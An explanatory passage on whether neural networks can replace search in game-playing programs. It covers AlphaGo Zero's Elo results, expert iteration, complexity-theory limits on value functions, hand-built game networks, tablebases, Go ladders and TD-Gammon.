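Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament as a separate player that did no search and always played the move to which it gave the highest probability. The programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
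| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also learned from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors. Search added 2,130 points. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, round this to 2,000 and take it as a hint that training better policy networks can't easily replace search.

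A gap of 2,130 points means the network would score about one point in 200,000 games. Nobody could measure that directly, so the estimate depends on results against players of intermediate strength. It also applies only to the policy output. A searchless player could instead use the value output to compare the positions after each legal move, but the tournament didn't include such a player. We also can't tell from one network how well a larger or better-trained one could play.

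A better network also made the program much stronger with the search method unchanged. In a separate comparison, replacing the older type of network with the newer one added over 600 points, and combining policy and value in a single network added around 600 more.

KataGo shows a similar pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that its network plays at the level of a weak professional without search, and gains about 325 rating points with 8 simulations per move and 1,762 with 512. These estimates assume that rating differences between versions of KataGo carry over to human opponents, which may not be true. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculations because ratings based only on games between related programs are unrealistically high.

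With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network leaves time for fewer simulations. Lan and colleagues studied this trade-off in NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal and a player who cannot move loses. Their small network took about an eighth as much computation per position as their large one. Used alone, the small network scored at most 323 points above a reference program, and the large one at most 472. A search that split the same computation equally between the two networks scored 527. The small network let the search look further ahead, while the large one gave more accurate values for the positions it scored.

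### Expert iteration

AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating its own search. Anthony and colleagues, who developed the same idea independently, call it expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search and the apprentice is a fast network. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself to generate positions.
2. The search analyses these positions, using the current network for guidance, and records how often it visited each move.
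3. The network trains on these records, learning to give each move a probability that matches its share of the visits.
4. The search starts using the new network, and the loop repeats.

Anthony and colleagues began with ordinary distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower system. The slower system, or expert, was MCTS playing Hex on a 9 by 9 board with 10,000 random simulations per move. After training on about 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the expert without using search. A single network evaluation had replaced the search with no visible loss of strength, although the board was small and the expert had no learned knowledge. This network then guided the search that scored 97% against plain MCTS. In later rounds, networks playing without search comfortably beat searches from earlier rounds.

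The visit shares contain more information than the search's final choice. A network trained on them was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose, although the two predicted that move almost equally well. The visit shares show when two moves are about equally good, and confusing such moves does little harm.

AlphaGo Zero trains its policy and value together by minimising

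(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The result of the game, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction. For each move, π is the probability from the search and p is the network's probability. The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when it agrees with the search. Because z comes from finished games, the network does more than learn to agree with its own earlier opinions.

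Anthony and colleagues' final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations per move. MoHex had dominated Hex tournaments since 2009. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their program.

### Why the loop can improve play, and why it can fail

The training loop improves play when the search chooses better moves than the network guiding it and the next network keeps some of that advantage. The search usually chooses better moves because it applies the rules exactly, sometimes reaches the end of the game, and can replace a doubtful judgement of one position with judgements of many later ones. After training, the network can apply what the search found to similar positions that the search never examined. A better network also makes the next search stronger, because the search runs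 fewer simulations of bad moves and scores positions more accurately.

The training loop can stop improving before it reaches perfect play because MCTS examines moves selectively. If the network gives a winning move almost no probability, the search may never try it, and the network is then trained to keep that probability low. Full minimax would change any evaluation that wasn't exact, so a loop that used it could stop only at perfect play.

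AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk during training by replacing a quarter of each move's probability in the current position with random noise. Anthony and colleagues used a selection rule that tries every move in the current position at least once. But trying a move once may not be enough if its strength depends on a precise continuation.

A new network can also be worse than the old one, or learn to beat it without improving against other opponents. AlphaGo Zero's training checked for the first problem by having each new network play 400 games against the current best. The new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of them, which an equally strong network would do by luck about 2% of the time. The test could not detect the second problem because it included no other opponents.

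Silver and colleagues removed the test in AlphaZero and updated the network continuously. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Anthony and colleagues also found no need for a test in Hex. The loop has worked reliably in several games, but no theorem guarantees that it will. The UCT proof covers a search with unlimited simulations and does not address whether a network can learn what the search finds.

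The main limit on AlphaGo Zero seems to have been how well its network could learn from the search. After 40 days of training, the search was still 2,130 Elo points stronger than the network trained to imitate it. In Hex, a network had matched the first search it copied, but that search used random games to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero's network imitated a search that used the network's output and improved whenever the network did.

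## Why can simple rules produce values that no small formula captures?

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was still far weaker than the search it imitated. Better training might have narrowed the gap, but the gap may also exist because a function that replaces search has to contain the consequences of the rules, which can be much more complicated than the rules themselves.

Computer scientists have built artificial problems in which they can prove that simple rules produce values no small formula captures. How each proof applies to neural networks depends on the kind of function it excludes.

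### A puzzle with four bits

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with a one-player puzzle. A position is a row of bits. On each turn the player picks two places and flips the bits there. If both picks are the same place, nothing changes. The player earns a point for every turn that begins with all the bits at 0, and the game lasts as many turns as there are bits. The value of a position is the most points the player can earn from it.

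With four bits, a player at 1100 can reach 0000 in one move by flipping the first two bits. A player at 1110 can never reach 0000, because each move changes the number of ones by two or leaves it the same. An odd number of ones therefore stays odd, and 0000 has zero ones, which is even.

| Starting position | Number of ones | Value over four turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 4 |
| 1100, or any other with two ones | 2 | 3 |
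| 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 1110, 1000, or any other with an odd number | 1 or 3 | 0 |

Any function that gives the right value must therefore separate even from odd numbers of ones. Mathematicians call this property parity.

Zhu and colleagues measure complexity with Boolean circuits, which combine bits using AND, OR and NOT gates. AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. They ask whether a function has circuits whose depth stays constant as the row's length n grows, while their size grows only polynomially (for example, as n² or n³ rather than 2<sup>n</sup>).

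The puzzle's rules pass this test. To award a point, a circuit checks that every bit is 0, which takes one NOT gate per bit and a single AND gate. To carry out a move, it flips each bit whose place the player picked exactly once. Each bit's new value depends only on its old value and the two places picked, so the circuit can update all the bits at the same time, and a longer row needs more gates but no more steps.

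Parity fails the test because changing any single bit changes the answer. Suppose a circuit has a layer of AND gates feeding one OR gate and should output 1 for even positions. Each AND gate can recognise only one position, because a gate that ignored any bit would accept an odd position along with an even one. The circuit therefore needs eight AND gates for four bits and 524,288 for 20 bits. Extra layers reduce the number of gates, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that no constant number of layers makes it polynomial in the number of bits.

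Parity is easy to compute if a circuit's depth can grow. The circuit can find the parity of each pair of bits, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 bits, this takes ten rounds and 1,023 small comparisons.

So the rules of this puzzle have small constant-depth circuits and its values do not, a result that has been proved unconditionally. But the puzzle is weak evidence for using search. Counting the ones shows immediately that an odd position can't succeed, while a search that knew only the rules and started from an odd position with 20 bits would have to visit all 524,288 odd positions before it could rule out success.

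### Majority problems

Zhu and colleagues then proved a similar result for a broader family of puzzles. A position in these puzzles consists of a row of n bits and a pointer to one of them. On each turn, the player either flips the bit at the pointer or moves the pointer to the next bit. The pointer visits every bit once, in an order fixed in advance, and stays at the last one. The player earns a point for every turn that begins with the pointer at the last bit and the row matching a target.

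Flipping each wrong bit takes one turn, so the value at the start is n + 1 minus the number of wrong bits. With three bits, the game lasts seven turns. If two bits are wrong, the player spends three turns moving the pointer and two flipping bits, which leaves two turns for scoring. This matches the formula, since 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

A function that computes this value therefore counts the wrong bits, and the count shows whether more than half of them are wrong. Razborov and Smolensky had proved that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need more than polynomial size to compute this majority. The rules of the puzzle, however, fit in small constant-depth circuits.

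The result holds for every target and every order in which the pointer can visit the places. In a second version, flips work only when the row meets a randomly chosen condition, much as chess allows a move only in certain positions. The result then holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the condition gets longer. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a random decision problem outside the family would usually show the same gap.

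### Threshold units and easy policies

Neural networks are not made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A unit in a network adds up weighted inputs, and it can act as a threshold, switching on when the total is high enough. One threshold unit is enough to compute a majority. Parity takes one more layer. Let T<sub>k</sub> be 1 if at least k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For four bits, the parity is

T<sub>1</sub> − T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> − T<sub>4</sub>

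For 1110 this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means odd, and for 1100 it gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, which means even. A row of n bits needs n threshold units and an output that adds up their results. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small networks with a constant number of layers can represent everything in the majority problems, including the values. Zhu and colleagues' theorem shows that values can be harder to represent than rules, but it gives no reason to think a neural network would fail on these puzzles.

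A player may not need the values. In the parity puzzle, flipping two ones whenever there are two is a perfect policy, since no move from an odd position makes a difference. In the majority problems, a perfect policy flips the bit at the pointer if it is wrong and otherwise moves on. Zhu and colleagues use this policy in their proof. Both policies fit in constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, so a program could play perfectly without search, using only the type of circuit that can't compute the values.

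### A value function with millions of pieces

*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an earlier example that concerns neural networks directly. In its problem, a position is a single number s between 0 and 1, and there are two moves. The first doubles s and drops the whole-number part. The second does the same but also adds 2<sup>−H</sup>, where H is roughly the number of future turns that matter. The player earns about one point on every turn that begins with s at ½ or more. The graph of each move has two or three straight pieces.

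The best policy is easier to see in binary. Doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left, and s is at least ½ when its first digit is 1. Leaving aside carries, the second move also changes the digit that arrives in place H. The player should therefore use the second move when digit H + 1, the next to arrive there, is 0. Suppose H is 4 and s is 0.10110. The fifth digit is 0, so the player uses the second move, which gives 0.0111 where plain doubling would give 0.0110. Three turns later the new 1 reaches first place and the player gets a point.

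As s rises from 0 to 1, binary digit H + 1 of s alternates between 0 and 1, so the best policy has 2<sup>H+1</sup> pieces. That is 32 pieces when H is 4 and over two million when H is 20. The value function is a fractal and is not smooth on any interval.

Dong and colleagues proved that even an approximately optimal policy can need many pieces. Any policy built from straight pieces that earns at least 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. Networks with the most common kind of unit (ReLU, which outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line) also produce functions built from straight pieces. They also proved that these networks can't produce enough pieces if the number of layers is fixed and the width grows only polynomially with H.

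If a program looks k turns ahead, the function it applies at the end needs only 2<sup>H−k+1</sup> pieces, so each extra turn of lookahead halves the number. With H at 20 and ten turns of lookahead, 2,048 pieces are enough. But there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, and trying them all increases the program's running time by roughly the same factor that lookahead reduces the function's size.

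The difficulty also depends on how the network receives the position. If it received the binary digits of s as separate inputs, the best policy would depend on only one digit, and Dong and colleagues' formula for the value is a weighted sum of the digits. A network with about H layers could also represent the values from s itself, but Dong and colleagues found such a design hard to train even on a small example.

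To see how common such problems are, they generated 1,000 at random, with rules of at most four straight pieces and a horizon of ten turns. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of the problems. When they adjusted the generator to make the rules fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the problems.

In one of the adjusted problems, whose best policy has 765 pieces, a network with 16,384 hidden units did not reach near-optimal play after a million training runs. Adding three turns of planning with learned rules brought play close to the optimum. A network of that width can have up to 16,385 pieces, which is easily enough to rank two moves correctly everywhere, so the obstacle may have been training. Dong and colleagues instead took the failure as a sign that the network could not represent the values.

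### Measurements on simulated robots

Artificial problems may not resemble real ones, so Zhu and colleagues also ran tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in robot control research. They trained an agent to control each of five simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker, and recorded its movements. Then they fitted small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, to the rules of motion, the reward, and the value of each action. In all five environments, the relative error was much larger for the values than for the rules or the reward. The values also had the largest error when they used networks of several other sizes.

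Feng and Zhong ran a similar test in four environments and included the policy as well. The error was largest for the values, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the rules and rewards.

These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that small networks are unable to represent the optimal values. Nobody knows the exact optimal values for these tasks, so Zhu and colleagues mostly used values from another neural network, which a network of the same size can represent perfectly. The errors show how well small networks fitted the data after a certain amount of training. Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic task whose values a sufficiently large network could not represent. They tried several, including a humanoid robot and a robot hand that turns a cube, but found none. Planning did help the agents learn from fewer trials, which is a separate advantage.

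### Steps that must happen in order

A stronger argument against searchless networks is based on circuit depth and applies even if the networks have threshold units. A network with 96 layers performs 96 sequential steps, however hard the position is. Each step can include an enormous amount of parallel work, but widening a layer does not add steps.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that for many important problems, extra parallel work can't replace extra steps in sequence. They use Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so a second solver working in parallel would not help much.

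Three classes of problem make the argument precise:

- TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when they have majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT. Parity and majority are both in it.
- TC also allows the depth to grow slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.
- P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

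Earlier researchers proved that one pass through a fixed-depth network, such as a transformer, can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> if the network's width is polynomial and its numbers have limited precision. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC. They assume that P contains such problems (TC ≠ P), which most complexity theorists believe but no one has proved.

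The standard example is working out the output of a Boolean circuit from a description of its gates. Going through the gates in order is easy, but each one may need the result of the one before. Feng and Zhong turned this into a puzzle in which each move evaluates one gate and the player scores if the last gate outputs 1. The best policy is simple because the player only has to take the gates in order, and the moves carry out the computation. Predicting the score in advance is as hard as any problem in P, so a small network of fixed depth can't do it unless TC<sup>0</sup> = P. A searchless player could therefore play perfectly without being able to tell beforehand whether it would score.

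Liu and colleagues' theorem on sequential decisions covers the choice of move as well as the value. The player sees two circuits of AND and OR gates with fixed inputs. One is a chain of k gates that all output 1, and the other may be complicated. The first move commits the player to one of the circuits. The player then picks gates from it and earns the depth of the deepest one if they all output 1, and nothing otherwise. The right first move therefore depends on whether the complicated circuit has a gate deeper than k that outputs 1.

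Suppose a decision rule in TC always earned at least 1% of the best possible reward. One could apply it in parallel to the same complicated circuit paired with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more gates. The chain length at which the rule changes its choice would give a rough estimate of how deep the ones go in the circuit. Kirousis and Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth even to within a constant factor is as hard as any problem in P, so such a rule would make TC equal to P. If TC ≠ P, then every rule in TC earns less than 1% of the best reward on some puzzles of this type, and the same is true for any other fixed percentage.

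This argument is much better than the one from parity, but it supports the use of serial steps in general, not specifically tree search. A player can solve the puzzle by evaluating the gates in order, without comparing alternative futures. Lookahead provides serial steps because each ply starts from the position the previous one produced. A network that repeats its layers and a language model that writes out its reasoning also provide them.

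Liu and colleagues note that their argument concerns the worst case, and that a parallel method might handle most cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, even when an exact one needs many steps. Their theorem rules out a guaranteed approximation for one family of puzzles, but it does not establish how often a typical game contains anything similar.

The theorem covers only circuits that a simple procedure can write out for every problem size. This limit matters a great deal for trained networks because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a long serial learning process might discover a good policy, which one could then compress into a fast one. Expert iteration is such a process. Ruling out the networks it produces would require the stronger assumption that no small, shallow circuits exist for these problems, however long anyone spends preparing them.

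Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on controlling a simulated humanoid in which a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. This suggests that the task is inherently serial but doesn't show it, because extra depth may help training for other reasons.

These results remain conditional despite progress in complexity theory during 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The result concerns circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying, and it implies neither TC ≠ P nor P ≠ NP. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of a logic problem called 3-SAT (Aaronson (2026), *Podcast about the Topic*),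 but none of the results above relied on it.

### What the complexity of chess implies

Moderately sized games of Nim have more possible moves than chess, yet a simple rule is enough to play them perfectly. Fraenkel therefore rejects the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many moves.

*Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) gives a better reason. On a fixed board, looking up a move in Shannon's dictionary would take constant time. To study how the difficulty grows, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein enlarged the board to n by n squares and dropped the fifty-move rule. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably can't be solved in polynomial time, so this one can't be either. Unlike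 the serial argument, this result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption.

This result applies to every program, including one that searches, so it does not favour search over evaluation functions. A program whose search time grows only polynomially with the size of the board must get some positions on large boards wrong.

The 1981 proof also depends on dropping the fifty-move rule. With a limit of that kind, games on an n by n board have polynomial length, and a program can search them using a polynomial amount of memory, though the search may take a very long time. The proof covers only perfect play, so it doesn't show how well a fast program could play if it made occasional mistakes.

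The theorem that chess takes exponential time also doesn't, by itself, rule out small evaluation functions, because it concerns a single program that works for every board size. A separate small circuit, prepared in advance, could still exist for each size, though most complexity theorists doubt it. If such circuits do exist, the theorem implies that no program can find them all in polynomial time. Otherwise, one could solve the game quickly by building the circuit and running it. Training a network for one board size is preparation of this kind, so the theorem sets no limit on how well a searchless network could play on the ordinary 8 by 8 board.

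## Which games reduce to a rule, and which need a plan?

The theorems about growing boards don't settle how short a perfect rule can be for one particular game. For small games, researchers can write a function and check it against exact values. Nim needs only a line of arithmetic, while small Connect Four needs a few rules and a list of exceptions. Some chess endgames add another difficulty, because a player can keep a won position forever without winning the game.

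### Nim and Wythoff's game

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. The rule Shannon cited uses an operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 for each binary column with an odd number of ones and 0 for the others. The player to move is losing when the result is all zeros. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, it is not:

| Pile | In binary |
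|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Exclusive-or | 010 |

The player to move can therefore win by making the middle column even. Changing the middle digit of 3 turns 011 into 001, so the player takes two matches and leaves 1, 4 and 5. The same change would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and no move adds matches, so this is the only winning move.

The Sprague–Grundy theorem states that every position in an impartial game, where both players have the same moves available, behaves like a single Nim pile of some size. Working out that size can still be very hard. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, mention Node Kayles and Geography, which are as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

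A short rule can also be hard to learn. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that it could handle only boards with fewer than ten piles. On larger boards, its value network did no better than guessing. Part of a chess or Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but covering even a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about the winner, so learning half the rule does not improve a network's predictions. Self-play makes this worse because a weak program's games often end with the wrong winner, and even a modest share of wrong labels can stop a network from learning parity.

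Wythoff's game has two piles. A player takes any number of matches from one pile, or the same number from both. The losing positions are (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7), (6, 10), and so on. If the piles differ by d, the position is lost when the smaller pile equals dφ rounded down, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. This formula is also short, but it is less obvious how to build it into a network.

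### Ten networks written by a language model

In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 write every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules, with no training. The model could run code, so it could solve a small game by exhaustive search and store the results in the weights. The finished networks did no search. Garrido Merchán checked eight of them against separately written programs that compute exact values, and tested the other two by playing games.

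The networks are built from simple units. Some switch on when several conditions all hold, and others when the position exactly matches a stored one. The exclusive-or of two binary digits a and b takes two ReLU units and equals R(a + b) − 2R(a + b − 1), where R(x) = max(0, x).

Most of the networks then score each legal move using a ranked list of tactics, such as winning at once or blocking the opponent's win. Each tactic has at least a hundred times the weight of the next, so a lower one can't outweigh a higher one. Where this ranking picks a wrong move, a stored exception for that position overrides it.

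| Game | Positions checked | Stored exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 | Perfect |
| Wythoff's game, piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 | Perfect |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | Perfect |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 | Perfect |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | Perfect |
| Othello, 4 × 4 | 45,387 | 2,537 | Perfect |
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | Games only | None | Lost all 800 games to search |
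| Othello, 8 × 8 | Games only | None | Lost all 800 games to search |
| King and rook against king | 175,168 | None | Won 0.57% of games |
| King and queen against king | 144,508 | None | Won 9.13% of games |

In Wythoff's game, the network stores a move for every position that isn't lost. Garrido Merchán argues that this table has to grow with the piles, because φ is irrational and no fixed network can compute the formula for piles of every size. But if pile size is limited, a much shorter test works. If a is the smaller pile and d is the difference between the piles, a position is lost exactly when φd − a is at least 0 and less than 1. For piles of 3 and 5 the result is 0.24, so the position is lost. For 3 and 6 it is 1.85, so it isn't. Two threshold units can make this comparison, with a few more to handle which pile is smaller, and 1.618 is accurate enough for piles of up to 100. Larger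 piles need more digits of φ but no more units. The game therefore doesn't require the table, which came from the way the model built the network.

How many exceptions the other games need depends more on their tactics than on their number of positions. Small Connect Four needed exceptions in 0.72% of positions and small Othello in 5.6%. In Connect Four a player can often see a winning move directly, while Othello has no equivalent of completing a line. Dots and Boxes had the highest rate after Wythoff's game, 13.6%, because "complete a box when possible" is a poor top rule. A player should sometimes decline a box to get a better split of the remaining ones.

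Another model, Claude Opus 5, built its own versions from the same brief. It also needed 751 exceptions in small Connect Four, but only 367 in Dots and Boxes. These counts are therefore upper limits, and a better choice of rules might reduce them.

### Did search alone beat the networks?

On the full boards, the networks had ranked tactics but no exceptions to them. The Connect Four network won over 99% of its games against opponents that moved at random, and the Othello network won about 87%. Both lost every game to alpha-beta programs that searched four plies ahead in Connect Four and three in Othello.

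Garrido Merchán describes an experiment in which the opponents had independently written evaluations that shared no code with the networks. In the abstract, however, he writes that the searching player had "the same hand-set evaluation" and two plies of search, which would have isolated the effect of search. In the conclusion he claims only that the two sides used the same kind of evaluation, and he leaves a test with one fixed evaluation to future work. The 1,600 losses therefore show that these networks were weaker than these opponents, but not how much of the difference came from search.

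Some networks without search won games against opponents that searched. Opus 5's Connect Four network won about 27% of its games against a four-ply search. A second network by Sonnet 5, built from scratch, won 21% moving first and 12% moving second against a six-ply search. An Othello network by Grok won 20 of 40 games against a two-ply search, although a later version by the same model lost all 40. The opponents differed, so these results don't show how playing strength changes with search depth, but they do show that a few plies of search don't always beat a hand-built network.

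Garrido Merchán also treats full-size Connect Four as unsolved, although Böck had published a table of all its positions the year before. With that table, someone could count how many exceptions the full board needs and compare the result with the 0.72% on the small board.

### Keeping a win and making progress

The two chess endgames are small enough to solve completely. King and rook can force mate in at most 16 moves, and king and queen in at most 10. Garrido Merchán tested the networks in 3,000 games each, against a defender that always chose the reply worst for the network.

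| Measure | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 100% | 100% |
| Gives mate when mate in one is available | 84.9% | 100% |
| Move brings forced mate closer | 6.99% | 39.06% |
| Wins the full game | 0.57% | 9.13% |

The rook network lost its rook for nothing in 58.5% of games and reached the 40-move limit in most of the rest. The queen network is more informative because it never lost its queen or gave an avoidable stalemate in any position or game, which is enough in this endgame to keep every won position won. Garrido Merchán counted a small Connect Four network as perfect if its moves kept the value of every position, and the queen network also met that standard. It still failed to mate within the move limit in 90.87% of games.

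Every move in Connect Four fills a square, so the game must end, and a player who always keeps a winning position will eventually complete a line. But in a chess endgame a player can shuffle between won positions without making progress, which is why the Syzygy tables also store distances. Raising the rook network's weight on giving check produced more immediate mates but longer games, because a check often drives the king to a square that doesn't help the attacker.

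In the abstract, Garrido Merchán attributes the failure to the architecture, a network that evaluates a position once without search. A later experiment in the same paper contradicts this. Opus 5 built a second version of each endgame network that stored the distance to mate for every position. These networks forced mate from all 175,168 rook positions within 16 moves and from all 144,508 queen positions within 10. Opus 5's rule-based versions could force mate from only 8.66% of rook positions and 29.16% of queen positions.

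A complete table always works, as Shannon's dictionary would for chess. The six perfect networks all had either an exact formula or stored exceptions, and the four that failed had neither. The endgames have about as many positions as small Connect Four, so the model could have stored exceptions there too. The comparison does show that ranked one-move tactics covered nearly all of small Connect Four but very little of the mating plan. Garrido Merchán measured a limit on finding a compact circuit by hand, and the queen network, with 38.9 million parameters, wasn't compact.

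There is a compact plan for the rook endgame. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that played king and rook against king without search, using a handful of rules about the distances between the pieces. It mated every time, though not in the fewest moves, and it sometimes took more than fifty. Training may also find rules that a designer misses, since trained chess networks can find some mates several moves long without search.

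The results also depend heavily on which model writes the weights. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved Nim and Wythoff's game but declined seven other tasks. It estimated that small Connect Four had about 100 million reachable positions, roughly a thousand times too many. Five open models with up to eight billion parameters, given one attempt and no tools, all failed at Nim. Nim does have a short rule, so a model's failure on the endgames doesn't show that they lack one.

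### Chess tables and solved checkers

For larger endgames, the only known way to play perfectly without search is to store a table. Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, the backward method that Böck used for Connect Four. The Syzygy tables, which revoof announced in 2018, cover 424 trillion seven-piece positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Generating them took five months on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads. In one position, the defender can hold out for 1,034 plies before losing a piece.

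There are about 38 quadrillion legal eight-piece positions, almost a hundred times as many as there are with seven pieces. Lichess' announcement of *Op1* describes a partial table that covers 1.3% of them and takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). The table contains positions where a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can be promoted until a capture takes place, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value, so the team did not have to compute most other eight-piece endings first. About half of the eight-piece endings that players reach are of this type. One win in the table takes 584 moves if players ignore the fifty-move rule, according to *Tablebase revelations* (2026). Lichess considers complete eight-piece tables "not on the horizon".

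Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, too many to store. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw by combining a table with search. The table covers all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and fits in 237 gigabytes, or 154 positions per byte. A forward search then connected the opening position to the table. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces leave the board quickly and most lines of play soon reach a stored position.

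The team kept only the top of the proof, about ten million positions, because storing all of it would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game goes past the stored part, the program has to search again, which takes about two minutes each time. The proof also covers only what is needed to avoid losing. If the opponent blunders, the program still gets at least a draw but may not find a win.

A player who always wants the best result doesn't need to store every position. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, counts the positions that can arise when one player follows a fixed perfect strategy and the other plays anything. Connect Four has 9,074 times as many reachable positions as this. Takizawa chose the moves using an existing complete solution, so the figure measures the saving in storage, not in the work of finding the strategy. Better compression may also help. Tests in *Compressed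 Game Solving* (2024) suggest that storage grows more slowly than the number of positions for the game Breakthrough and, to a lesser extent, for chess.

### Learning rules from solved endgames

A program might also learn a short rule from the examples in a table. Ross Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, began trying this in the late 1970s with king and rook against king and knight. His program, ID3, built decision trees, which classify a position by asking a series of questions about its features. It learned fast, correct rules for deciding whether the side with the knight was lost within two plies, and then within three.

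Quinlan had to find suitable features himself, and doing so for the three-ply task took him nearly two months. Most of the compression came from these features. In a 1986 paper he reported that 49 yes-or-no features reduced 1.4 million chess positions to 715 distinct descriptions. A tree that classified them all correctly had about 150 nodes. Trees that ID3 learned from a random fifth of the descriptions classified about 84% of the others correctly. That accuracy is useful for an estimate but far too low to replace the table.

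No tree can separate two positions that have the same description but different values. Each extra ply tends to bring in relationships between pieces that the existing features leave out, so the designer must find new features. Neural networks remove this work by learning their own features, but the Nim results show that they can miss a feature that a person could state in a sentence.

### Ladders in Go

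A ladder in Go is easy to search but hard to judge at a glance, because the local pattern looks the same whether or not the group can escape. One player threatens to capture a group, the other extends it by one stone, and the threat repeats diagonally across the board. The group dies at the edge if the path is clear, but if one of the defender's stones lies in the way, perhaps a dozen points from where the ladder began, the group escapes and the attacker's position is usually ruined.

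Nearly every move in a Go ladder is forced, so a program that follows only the ladder has very few branches to search, even when the sequence lasts dozens of plies. A general search divides its effort between the ladder and many other moves. A network without search must carry information about a distant stone that affects the ladder across the board and relate it to the right group.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, and Yuandong Tian and colleagues at Facebook found a similar weakness in ELF OpenGo, their 2019 reimplementation of AlphaZero's method for Go. They tested successive versions on a set of ladders, and the program still made mistakes late in training, even though it could beat top professionals. KataGo's creator, David Wu, described a simpler solution the same year. KataGo runs a small dedicated search to find which groups a ladder can capture and includes the results in the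 network's input, so the network only has to learn how to use them.

### Backgammon and TD-Gammon

Backgammon is the main early example of a learned evaluation that needed very little search. Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained TD-Gammon by having a network play against itself and adjust each estimate of the result towards the next one. The first version scored the position after each legal move and searched no deeper. It lost only 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1, after 1.5 million training games, also considered the opponent's possible rolls and replies. It lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

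In papers during the 1990s, Tesauro gave several reasons why a learned evaluation function worked so well in backgammon. Two dice give 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so every extra ply multiplies the number of positions by roughly 400. Neither programs nor people can search far. Because of the dice, moving one piece by one point usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess moving a piece by one square can turn a win into a loss. The dice also led the program into a wide range of positions during training, without any special exploration method.

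The network's estimates didn't have to be very accurate. They could be off by about a tenth of a point, more than the usual difference between two good moves. But the positions after two candidate moves tend to be similar, so the network often makes almost the same error on both and still ranks the better move first.

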